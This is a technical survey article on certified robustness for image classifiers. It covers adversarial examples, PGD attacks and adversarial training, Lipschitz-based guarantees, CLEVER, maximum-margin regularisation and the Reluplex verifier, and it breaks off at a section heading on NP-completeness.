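# Certified robustness of classifiers: formal guarantees and interval bound propagation

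## Adversarial examples and what a certificate proves

Certified robustness is a guarantee about a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. A certificate for one photograph is a mathematical proof that no alteration up to a stated size changes the class the program assigns to it. Researchers turned to such proofs because neural networks with excellent test scores make obvious mistakes on images altered too slightly for a person to notice, and because most early defences against this failed.

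### Logits, margins and perturbation balls

A neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. A margin is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of another class. If a picture of a cat has logits of 4.1 for "cat", 2.6 for "dog" and −0.3 for "truck", its margins are 1.5 and 4.4. The prediction is correct when every margin is positive, so an attacker needs to push only one below zero.

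A proof has to cover a definite set of altered images, usually a perturbation ball, which contains all inputs within distance ε of the original in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm measures Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. A change of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.02 to three values has an ℓ∞ size of 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.037. An ℓ∞ limit of ε allows an attacker to change every pixel value by up to ε at the same time.

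Image files typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. With ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, each value can move up or down by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Such changes are hard to see, but they allow a vast number of images. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, and with 17 options for each, the ball holds roughly 10^3780 digital images, far too many to check one at a time. The ball also only roughly matches the set of images that look the same to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm matches human perception perfectly.

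Most experiments use small images. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale 28×28 images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour 32×32 images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, and is much harder to classify. TinyImageNet is harder still, with 200 classes of 64×64 images.

### How small changes fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong class, and looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that would move the image into that class. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for neural networks, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss, a penalty that falls as the network favours the chosen class. They adjusted the weight until the prediction flipped. This worked for every sample they tried on every network they studied.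 An average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label every photograph in one set "ostrich". *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), credits Battista Biggio's group with independently finding the same weakness in support vector machines as well as neural networks.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which left them hardly readable, and still measured 51% accuracy. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The harmful inputs are evidently rare within the ball, and a tester who samples at random will probably miss them. Some are also misclassified by networks other than the one they were built for. When examples built against one MNIST model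 were tested on another, the second model's error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct class, δ the perturbation, θ the network's weights and L the loss. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the perturbation in the ball that makes the loss as high as possible. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that minimise this worst-case loss.

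For the attacker's task they used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one step:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x(t)) )

The sign of the gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The attack moves every value by α in that direction, and the projection Π returns any value that has left the ball to its edge. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 levels and α to 2. If the gradient sign stays positive, a value that starts at 120 rises to 122, 124, 126 and then 128, where the projection holds it. PGD often starts from a random point in the ball, and a careful evaluator restarts it several times.

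Adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training images and updates the weights on the perturbed versions, with their correct labels. This made networks much more robust to the attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly (its standard accuracy) and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% standard accuracy after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered it by 7.9 percentage points. On MNIST, with the far larger budget of ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts.

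Both MNIST measurements used the same network and differed only in the attacker's effort. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think that a still better attack would not lower the figure much further. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

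The loss at the point PGD reaches is at most the true maximum so, as Brau and colleagues put it, adversarial training in practice minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Training can reduce that bound without lowering the true maximum, and the procedure does not measure the gap between them.

### Why surviving an attack proves nothing

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a case where projected gradient descent (PGD) missed an adversarial example. The attack targeted a small convolutional network on an image of an "eight", with ε = 0.1, 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts. The network still predicted "eight" on the worst perturbation PGD found, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found a perturbed image that it classified as a "two". PGD follows the slope of the loss from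 its starting points, so it misses any region of high loss that no uphill path from those points reaches.

New attacks have defeated many published defences. Defensive distillation trained a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks that succeeded against it on 100% of images. Other groups tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined. One of these methods added an extra class for adversarial inputs and caught 98.5% of attacks by an adversary who did not know about it. Attacks designed to evade it succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger on average.

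*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without certificates that the ICLR conference had accepted that year, and found that seven had the same flaw. They made the gradient useless to an attacker, by design or by accident, without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. This step function has no useful slope, so Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 fell from the published 80% to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding.

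Adversarial training was one of the two defences whose claims they could not reduce, so a good score under strong attack is some evidence of robustness. But because that score is an average, it can hide inputs on which an adversarially trained network is much weaker. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing ones that seemed close to a decision boundary, and then trained adversarially. At ε = 8/255 their attack succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images, and it restored the original class for 91.1% of the mislabelled images whose wrong label the network had learned. They picked those images for fragility, and an image is presumably easier to flip when the flip returns it to its true label, so the second figure is weak evidence about typical inputs.

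Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to discredit a defence, whereas its designer has to rule out every attack, including those not yet invented.

### From attacks to proofs

Ruling out every attack means finding the smallest value that any margin takes in the ball. If this worst-case margin is positive, the prediction is correct everywhere in the ball, and a proof that it is positive is a certificate. An attack evaluates the margins only at particular points, so it can only show that the worst-case margin is no larger than the smallest margin it finds. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) similarly note in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that a successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change a decision, whereas a guarantee requires a lower bound.

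For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. Suppose the margin is 2a − 3b plus a constant, where a and b are two pixel values, and equals 0.4 for the original image. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attacker's best move is to lower a and raise b by 0.05 each, which lowers the margin by 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. The margin therefore cannot fall below 0.15, which certifies the classification for that budget. With a budget of 0.1, the reduction doubles to 0.5, so the margin can reach −0.1 and an adversarial example exists. A deep network has no such formula because the effect of changing one pixel depends on all the others.

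A certificate covers one input, one norm and one ε. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate on its own shows only that a prediction is stable, and a network that is confidently wrong about an image can be provably wrong throughout the ball. Test images come with correct labels, so evaluators can count only the predictions that are both correct and provably stable. Without a label for a new image, a certificate can establish only stability. A single counterexample inside the ball refutes a certificate, as Jung and Szyller note, whereas an accuracy of 45.8% under attack already allows for failures.

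### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an image and an ε and tries to prove robustness. It is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. Some methods are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, settles every case, so if it finds no proof, an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier is sound but may fail to prove that a robust input is robust.

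Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, report that complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common kind of unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. In the worst case, the known complete methods take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers avoid this by using a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can reach. The smallest margin over this larger set is a lower bound on the true worst-case margin. Suppose the true value is 0.4. A loose relaxation might give −0.2, which is inconclusive, while a tighter one might give 0.1, which proves robustness. If the true value is −0.3, every valid lower bound is −0.3 or less, so no relaxation can produce a false certificate.

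### Certified, true and empirical accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a verifier proves to be correctly classified everywhere in the ball. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly after a stated set of attacks. The true robust accuracy, which is usually unknown, lies between them:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

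If a verifier proves 60 of 100 test images robust and an attack breaks 25, including any that the network misclassifies without perturbation, the other 15 are undecided because both the proof and the attack failed. Certified accuracy is then 60%, empirical robust accuracy is 75%, and the true robust accuracy is between the two, inclusive. A stronger attack that breaks 5 of the undecided images would lower the upper bound to 70%, and a tighter verifier that proves another 6 robust would raise the lower bound to 66%, with no change to the network. A paper that reports a certified accuracy above its accuracy under attack, for the same network, images and ball, contains a mistake.

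Undecided images count against certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a relaxation if the solver ran out of time, and counted any image still undecided as attackable. Terms vary between papers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of images that a verifier proves robust, which is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, although the term usually means the share that withstands attacks, which is an upper bound.

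For a network trained with standard training, or only against attacks, the undecided group can be very large. Li and colleagues note that complete verifiers can certify high robustness in small adversarially trained networks, but that most incomplete verifiers cannot. A network may well be robust without there being a proof that is practical to compute. Certified training tries to close that gap by changing the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the method as replacing the attack in the inner maximisation with an incomplete verifier's bound, so that training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

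## 2017: robustness guarantees from bounds on the gradient

Certifying a linear classifier takes a one-line calculation because each pixel value affects the margin at a fixed rate. In a nonlinear classifier the rate varies from input to input, but an upper limit on it still limits how far the margin can fall. In 2017, Hein and Andriushchenko used this idea to derive a guarantee for any classifier whose logits vary smoothly with the input. Using the guarantee requires a proven limit on the rate, and they proved one only for kernel methods and networks with a single hidden layer.

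### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the class that a classifier predicts for an image x, and let g_j(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) be its margin over another class j. The gradient ∇g_j lists how fast this margin changes with each pixel value. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the small changes add up to an integral:

g_j(x + δ) = g_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ⟨∇g_j(x + tδ), δ⟩ dt

The angle brackets stand for an inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. Hölder's inequality limits the size of an inner product by the sizes of its two parts, |⟨a, b⟩| ≤ ‖a‖_q · ‖b‖_p, provided that 1/p + 1/q = 1. For perturbations measured in ℓ2, the gradient norm is also ℓ2. For ℓ∞ perturbations it is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values. Now let L_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇g_j‖_q anywhere in the ball of radius R around x. If δ stays inside that ball, then

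g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j(R) · ‖δ‖_p

The margin over class j therefore stays positive while ‖δ‖_p is below g_j(x)/L_j(R). Because L_j(R) covers only gradients inside the ball, the argument fails for perturbations longer than R, and the guarantee can never exceed R. Theorem 2.1 takes the smaller of these two limits and then picks the best R:

α = max over R > 0 of min{ min over j ≠ c of g_j(x)/L_j(R), R }

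No perturbation of size α or less changes the prediction.

The gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere, so R drops out and the guarantee is exact. Suppose there is one rival class, the margin is 0.4, and the weights of the two classes differ by (3, 4). The ℓ2 norm of this difference is 5, so the certified radius is 0.4/5 = 0.08. The perturbation (−0.048, −0.064) has that length and lowers the margin by 0.144 + 0.256 = 0.4, to zero. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the relevant norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the radius is 0.4/7, or about 0.057. Lowering both pixel values by that amount also brings the margin to zero.

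With a nonlinear classifier, the choice of R matters. Take a margin of 0.6 and suppose that the gradient norm within distance R is at most 2 + 10R. At R = 0.1 the ratio is 0.6/3 = 0.2, but the guarantee is only 0.1 because the bound covers nothing further out. At R = 0.3 the ratio has fallen to 0.6/5 = 0.12. The best choice is where the two limits meet, R(2 + 10R) = 0.6, which gives a certified radius of about 0.165. Hein and Andriushchenko located this crossing by binary search. (They describe their gradient bound for networks as decreasing in R. By their own formula it increases, so the ratio decreases, and the search works.)

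A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which it can change per unit of distance. L_j(R) is a local constant because it bounds this rate only near x, whereas a global constant has to hold for every possible input. If the global constant in the last example were 10, it would certify a radius of only 0.6/10 = 0.06. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that global constants suit the problem poorly because an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant logits over large regions and changes sharply between them. Those sharp transitions determine the global constant, which applies even to images far from any of them.

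### Computing the gradient bound

The theorem yields a certificate only if the number used for L_j(R) is at least the true maximum. Finding that maximum exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so Hein and Andriushchenko derived upper bounds on it for two kinds of classifier, both for ℓ2 perturbations.

A kernel method scores a new image by its similarity to the training images. With a Gaussian kernel, the logit of class j is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x_r − x‖²), one for each training image x_r. The squared gradient norm of a margin is then a sum over all pairs of training images. Each term is the product of two weights, an inner product and two exponentials. For each pair, Hein and Andriushchenko found the largest and smallest values of the inner product and of the exponentials within the ball, combined them to make the term as large as possible, and added up the results. No single point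 in the ball produces all these worst cases at once, so the total can be far above the true maximum. They call the bound "not very tight". It is also slow to compute because MNIST's 60,000 training images form 3.6 billion ordered pairs, so they evaluated the guarantee only for the best setting of each training method.

For the neural network, they replaced the ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus, because the ReLU has a kink at zero and the theorem needs a continuous gradient. The slope of the softplus unit is 1/(1 + e^(−10z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as its input z increases. Within an ℓ2 ball of radius R, the input of a unit with weights u_r can change by at most R‖u_r‖₂ in either direction, so the unit's slope has a known minimum and maximum. Suppose a unit's input is −0.3, its weights have norm 1, and R = 0.1. The input then stays between −0.4 and −0.2, and the slope between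 about 0.02 and 0.12. A global bound has to allow for slopes up to 1, which is more than eight times the local maximum for this nearly inactive unit.

The squared gradient norm of the margin is a sum over pairs of hidden units r and m:

‖∇g_j(y)‖₂² = Σ over r, m of β_rm · slope_r(y) · slope_m(y)

The coefficient β_rm depends only on the weights. Where it is positive, Hein and Andriushchenko insert the two maximum slopes, and where it is negative, they insert the two minimum slopes. The square root of the total is an upper bound on L_j(R).

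They note that the same technique works in principle for any number of layers, but requires following almost every path through the network separately. With three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, about a billion paths lead from one pixel to one logit. They name tight lower bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation

A classifier gets a large guarantee when its margins are large and their gradients small. The usual cross-entropy loss already rewards large margins. For the gradients, Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty, the Cross-Lipschitz regulariser:

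Ω(f) = 1/(nK²) · Σ over i, l, m of ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂²

Here n is the number of training images, K is the number of classes, and l and m run over all classes. Training minimises the average loss plus λΩ, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the same function to every logit changes neither the margins nor this penalty, though it can change a penalty on each logit's own gradient.

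The regulariser measures gradients only at the training images, while the guarantee depends on the largest gradient anywhere in a ball around the image. One reviewer of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper reported finding adversarial examples even where the gradient norm was small, and wondered whether distances in a p-norm reflect what people see. The theorem allows for such examples if the gradient is small at the image but larger nearby. Training with the regulariser therefore makes large guarantees more likely, but each image still needs its own bound.

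### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Hein and Andriushchenko compared the certified radius with the size of the perturbation an attack needed to change the prediction. Their attack approximates the classifier by a linear one, computes the smallest perturbation that would fool the approximation while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, and adjusts the result by binary search until it reaches the decision boundary. For kernel methods on MNIST, the certified radius and the attack distance differed greatly. The test error below is 100% minus the standard accuracy, and the distances are averages in ℓ2.

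| Training of the kernel method | Test error | Attack distance | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 2.23% | 2.39 | 0.037 |
| Standard regularisation | 1.48% | 1.91 | 0.058 |
| Cross-Lipschitz | 1.44% | 3.12 | 0.045 |

In the kernel experiments, cross-Lipschitz training gave the lowest test error and the largest attack distance, but a smaller certified radius than standard regularisation. Its attack distance was almost 70 times its certified radius. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute this gap to the looseness of their bound, which is plausible, although a weak attack would also widen it. Either way, these results do not support the paper's general claim that the regulariser improves the guarantees.

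Hein and Andriushchenko trained neural networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 softplus units, using their Cross-Lipschitz regulariser, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or dropout (switching off random units during training). On MNIST, the Cross-Lipschitz networks had larger certified radii and attack distances than the others, with similar or lower test error. Adversarial training on half of each batch increased both, while adding randomly rotated and cropped images did not. On CIFAR-10, when training included such altered images, the regulariser did well on attack distance and test error but did not clearly improve the certified radii. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that the network was too simple for CIFAR-10. They describe certified radii and attack distances as "not too far away" from each other, and present these results in plots without a table of values.

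They tabulated the guarantees from local and global constants, and the local guarantee was larger for every regulariser on both datasets. On MNIST, the global guarantee was on average 69% of the local one without regularisation, 48% with dropout and 21% with Cross-Lipschitz training. On CIFAR-10, the averages ranged from 24% with weight decay down to 13% with dropout, and the 13% figure is the basis for their statement that local guarantees are up to eight times better. They expected global bounds to be too coarse to be useful in deep networks, because a global bound multiplies the norms of successive layers.

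On one image of a "1", the attack needed an ℓ2 change of 1.2 to fool the network trained with weight decay, and 2.6 to fool the one trained with the Cross-Lipschitz regulariser. The first altered digit was still clearly a "1", but the second lay visibly between a "1" and an "8", so its new label was defensible. Hein and Andriushchenko also tried the regulariser on a 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. The changes needed to fool the network were two to three times as large as with weight decay and dropout, but accuracy fell slightly and training took about ten times as long. They had no usable bound for so deep a network, so they could not tell how much of this gain was real robustness and how much came from the attack failing to find smaller changes.

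### The claim to be first

According to its abstract, the paper gives formal guarantees on robustness "for the first time". A conference reviewer agreed that, to their knowledge, this was the first guarantee for individual examples, but found the experiments uninformative because they used very simple models on small datasets.

As worded, the claim is too broad. Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex the same year, an exact solver for ReLU networks that can also prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the prediction for a given image. Hein and Andriushchenko do not cite it. A year later, in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) counted Reluplex among the methods that look for the minimal perturbation of each test image. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*,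 list further verification work from 2017 by Ehlers and by Huang and colleagues. Even the layer-by-layer Lipschitz constants that Szegedy and colleagues computed in 2013 give a guarantee of sorts, since one can divide a margin by a global constant, although Szegedy and colleagues did not use them to certify individual images.

Theorem 2.1 seems to have a more limited advantage over the solvers. Weng and colleagues consider the solvers practical only for very small networks, whereas the theorem requires no search over cases. It also adapts to each image and covers kernel methods, which the solvers for ReLU networks did not address.

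### CLEVER: estimating the local constant

Weng and colleagues wanted a robustness measure for large networks, where nobody could compute a useful upper bound on the local constant. They kept the formula from Theorem 2.1, extended the argument to ReLU networks by using one-sided slopes at the kinks, and replaced the upper bound with a statistical estimate. They called the score CLEVER, for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness.

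To estimate L_j(R), Weng and colleagues draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around the image, calculate the gradient norm of the margin at each point, and keep the largest value in each batch. Extreme value theory shows that, under suitable conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. They fit one of these, the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 batch maxima and use the fitted upper end as their estimate of L_j(R). The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at the ball's radius. For nearly all images, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the reverse Weibull family.

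The method was fast enough for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs, where each input has 150,528 values. But the fit can underestimate the true maximum, which makes the score too high. A valid lower bound cannot exceed the distance at which an attack succeeds, but in Weng and colleagues' own results for Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, the ℓ2 score exceeded that distance on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the attack's target class. For the two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of images.

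The score did no better on small networks. In one test, on a network with a single hidden layer of softplus units, the same size as Hein and Andriushchenko's, the average score exceeded the average distance of attacks aimed at the most likely wrong class. The averages were 1.383 and 1.128 on MNIST, and 0.599 and 0.262 on CIFAR-10. Weng and colleagues regard the score as accurate for most examples, which may be good enough for ranking networks. But it fails as a certificate, because a user cannot tell which images are the exceptions.

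*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that the error can be arbitrarily large. Rounding each pixel value to one of 255 levels before it enters an ordinary, vulnerable network hardly changes what the network computes, but it makes the output a step function of the original input, with zero slope almost everywhere. The gradients that CLEVER samples are then all zero, so it rates the network as extremely robust.

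CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a very steep ramp. This makes the function Lipschitz continuous, with an enormous constant. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, the chance that any of 512,000 random samples of a 784-pixel image touches one is about 0.0004. Goodfellow added that because digital computers round every number, something similar can happen by accident when a unit saturates and its computed slope becomes exactly zero. The user would get a good score and no warning. Goodfellow argued that an estimate of a bound should therefore not be treated as a bound.

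Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can apply the rounding when running the network and ignore it when computing gradients, much as Athalye and colleagues did to defeat thermometer encoding. Weng and colleagues tried this on a 121-layer ImageNet network, with either colours rounded to 3 bits or JPEG compression. For a random target class, the average score was 0.356 without either step, 0.262 with rounding and 0.278 with compression, so neither step made the network look more robust.

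That deals with the staircase when the designer knows it is there. Goodfellow had already granted that users who know about the problem might remove it, but was more concerned about those who don't. The reply offers no way to detect the problem, and it doesn't answer the logical objection that no finite sample of gradients gives an upper bound on the maximum gradient.

The reply did contain a useful formal guarantee that also accounts for how fast the gradient changes. If the margin is γ, the gradient norm at the image is b, and the curvature in the ball is at most a, then a perturbation of size r leaves a margin of at least γ − br − ar²/2. In the earlier example, where γ = 0.6, b = 2 and a = 10, this bound reaches zero at r = 0.2, compared with 0.165 from Theorem 2.1. The new radius is larger because the bound lets the gradient grow along the path, whereas Theorem 2.1 assumes the largest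 gradient in the ball for the whole path. However, Weng and colleagues again estimated the curvature by sampling, so their second-order scores are not certificates either. On a 7-layer CIFAR-10 network, the two kinds of score were similar on average.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) classifies CLEVER as a statistical method and repeats Goodfellow's point that it is not sound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant.

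### Training for large linear regions

Croce and colleagues went back to proofs and used the structure of ReLU networks to avoid bounding the gradient. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function of the image, however many layers it has. The inputs that share one pattern of states form a linear region, a body with flat faces, and at each face some unit would switch.

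Two distances give a guarantee. The first, d_B, is the distance from the image to the nearest face of its region. Each unit's input is linear inside the region, so the distance to that unit's face is the absolute value of the input divided by the norm of its gradient. The second, d_D, is the distance at which the region's linear function would change its prediction. As for any linear classifier, this is the smallest ratio of a margin to the norm of its gradient. If d_D is no larger than d_B, the decision boundary lies within the region and d_D is the exact size of the minimal adversarial perturbation. Otherwise, the prediction cannot change before distance d_B, so d_B is a lower bound. This guarantee is the same as the formula of Theorem 2.1 with R set to d_B, since the gradient is constant up to that distance.

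Suppose an image has a margin of 0.4 and a gradient norm of 5, so that d_D = 0.08. If one hidden unit has an input of −0.1 and a gradient norm of 5, it switches at distance 0.02, so the method can certify only 0.02. If training moves every unit's switching point to a distance of at least 0.15, the method certifies the full 0.08 and proves that nothing larger is possible.

Ordinary training produces tiny regions, so Croce and colleagues added a penalty that enlarges them, the maximum margin regulariser:

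MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D(x)/γ_D)

The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances, and each term is zero once the image is at least that far from the corresponding boundary. During training, d_D is negative for misclassified images, so they always incur a penalty. In practice, the penalty is an average over several of the nearest faces, with fewer faces used as training proceeds.

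To test the effect of the region term, Croce and colleagues also trained networks with the decision-boundary term alone. On MNIST, with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, adding the region term roughly doubled the average ℓ2 distance that a verifier could prove, from 0.35 to 0.69. The average distance an attack needed was 1.69 with or without it. Test error was somewhat higher with the region term, at 1.51% against 0.93%.

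Croce and colleagues also used the exact distances to test how closely an attack could approach the minimal perturbation. On a set of German traffic signs, the condition d_D ≤ d_B held with the same architecture for 12,596 of 12,630 test images, so they knew the true minimal perturbation for nearly all of them. Carlini and Wagner's attack, then among the strongest, overestimated it by at least 10% on 2,330 images, and by 235% in the worst case. The attack also took almost ten times as long as computing the exact answers. The condition usually held for far fewer images, about 11% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 0.2% on MNIST, and almost none with convolutional networks, the type that most image classifiers use.

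For convolutional networks, the regulariser helped by making other verifiers effective. Exact solvers take longer when more units might switch within the ball, and larger regions mean fewer such units. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, a solver limited to two minutes per image spent almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 images and left nearly all of them undecided. With the regulariser, the solver took between 35 and 79 minutes and decided at least 99.3% of the images.

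The table gives accuracies for convolutional networks under ℓ∞ perturbations. The certified and empirical figures cover the first 1,000 test images. An image counts as certified if either the exact solver or a convex relaxation proved it robust.

| Dataset and ε | Training | Standard | Certified | Empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 99.2% | 0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial + MMR | 98.8% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
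| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 73.0% | 11.5% | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial + MMR | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.1% |

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 97% of images, but none could be certified. Adding the regulariser completely closed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, and lowered standard accuracy by 0.4 points. On CIFAR-10, it increased certified accuracy fourfold but lowered standard accuracy by 8.4 points. A rival method that trained directly on the bounds from a convex relaxation had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 52.0%, but lower standard accuracy, at 61.1%.

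## 2017 to 2018: exact solvers and convex relaxations

Croce and colleagues could certify an image only up to the nearest point where a ReLU unit might switch on or off, or up to the decision boundary if that was closer. Exact solvers can certify past the switching point by covering every combination of unit states that can occur in the ball. Because the number of combinations can be very large, other researchers used convex relaxations and trained networks to keep their margins positive under them.

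### Robustness as a search over unit states

A ReLU unit is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. When every unit's state is fixed, the network is linear, so finding the smallest margin for that combination of states is a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves linear programs quickly. The smallest result over all combinations is the true worst-case margin.

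Take a toy network with two hidden units and one input x, which can range from −1 to 2 within the perturbation ball. Its margin is

g(x) = 1.5 − max(0, x) + 2 · max(0, x − 1)

When both units are inactive, x is at most 0 and the margin is 1.5. When only the first unit is active, x lies between 0 and 1 and the margin is 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. When both are active, x is at least 1 and the margin is x − 0.5, which is also at least 0.5. The remaining combination cannot occur because it would need x to be at most 0 and at least 1. The worst-case margin is 0.5, so the prediction is robust.

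Both units here are unstable, meaning their inputs can be negative or positive within the computed bounds. A stable unit has only one possible state, so k unstable units allow up to 2^k combinations. That is 4 for the toy network, about a million for 20 unstable units and about 2 × 10^90 for 300. An exact solver is practical only if it can rule out most combinations without checking each one.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

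*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) builds such a solver on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. To prove a property, a user asks Reluplex for an input that violates it, and the property holds if none exists. The simplex method keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs the values that are out of range. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It repairs out-of-range values first and mismatched ReLUs afterwards. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

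Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes max(0, v) + max(0, −v) for v between 0 and 1. Reluplex checks whether the output can be 0.5 or more. It starts with all values at zero and raises the output to 0.5, so the first unit has to output 0.5 while its input is still 0. It then raises that input to 0.5, which makes v equal to 0.5 and the second unit's input −0.5. These values satisfy every constraint, which shows without a split that the output can be 0.5. On larger networks, each split also tightens the bounds on other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units fixed the state of the rest. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the same algorithm to verify convolutional networks.

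The test case for Reluplex was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers. It takes five measurements, such as the distance and direction of an intruding aircraft, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right. With a limit of four hours per query, none of five general-purpose solvers solved more than three of eight simple queries. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

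Realistic safety properties took much longer. For two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, Reluplex proved in about 11 hours that none of the 42 networks tested would advise "clear of conflict". Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the lookup table, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations.

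Katz and colleagues checked one network's robustness at five input points, with perturbations measured in ℓ∞. For one point, they found an adversarial example at size 0.05 and proved that none existed at 0.025. The slowest of these proofs took four hours, although the network takes only five input values, compared with 784 for an MNIST image. Their implementation used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. They monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

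### Why verification is NP-complete

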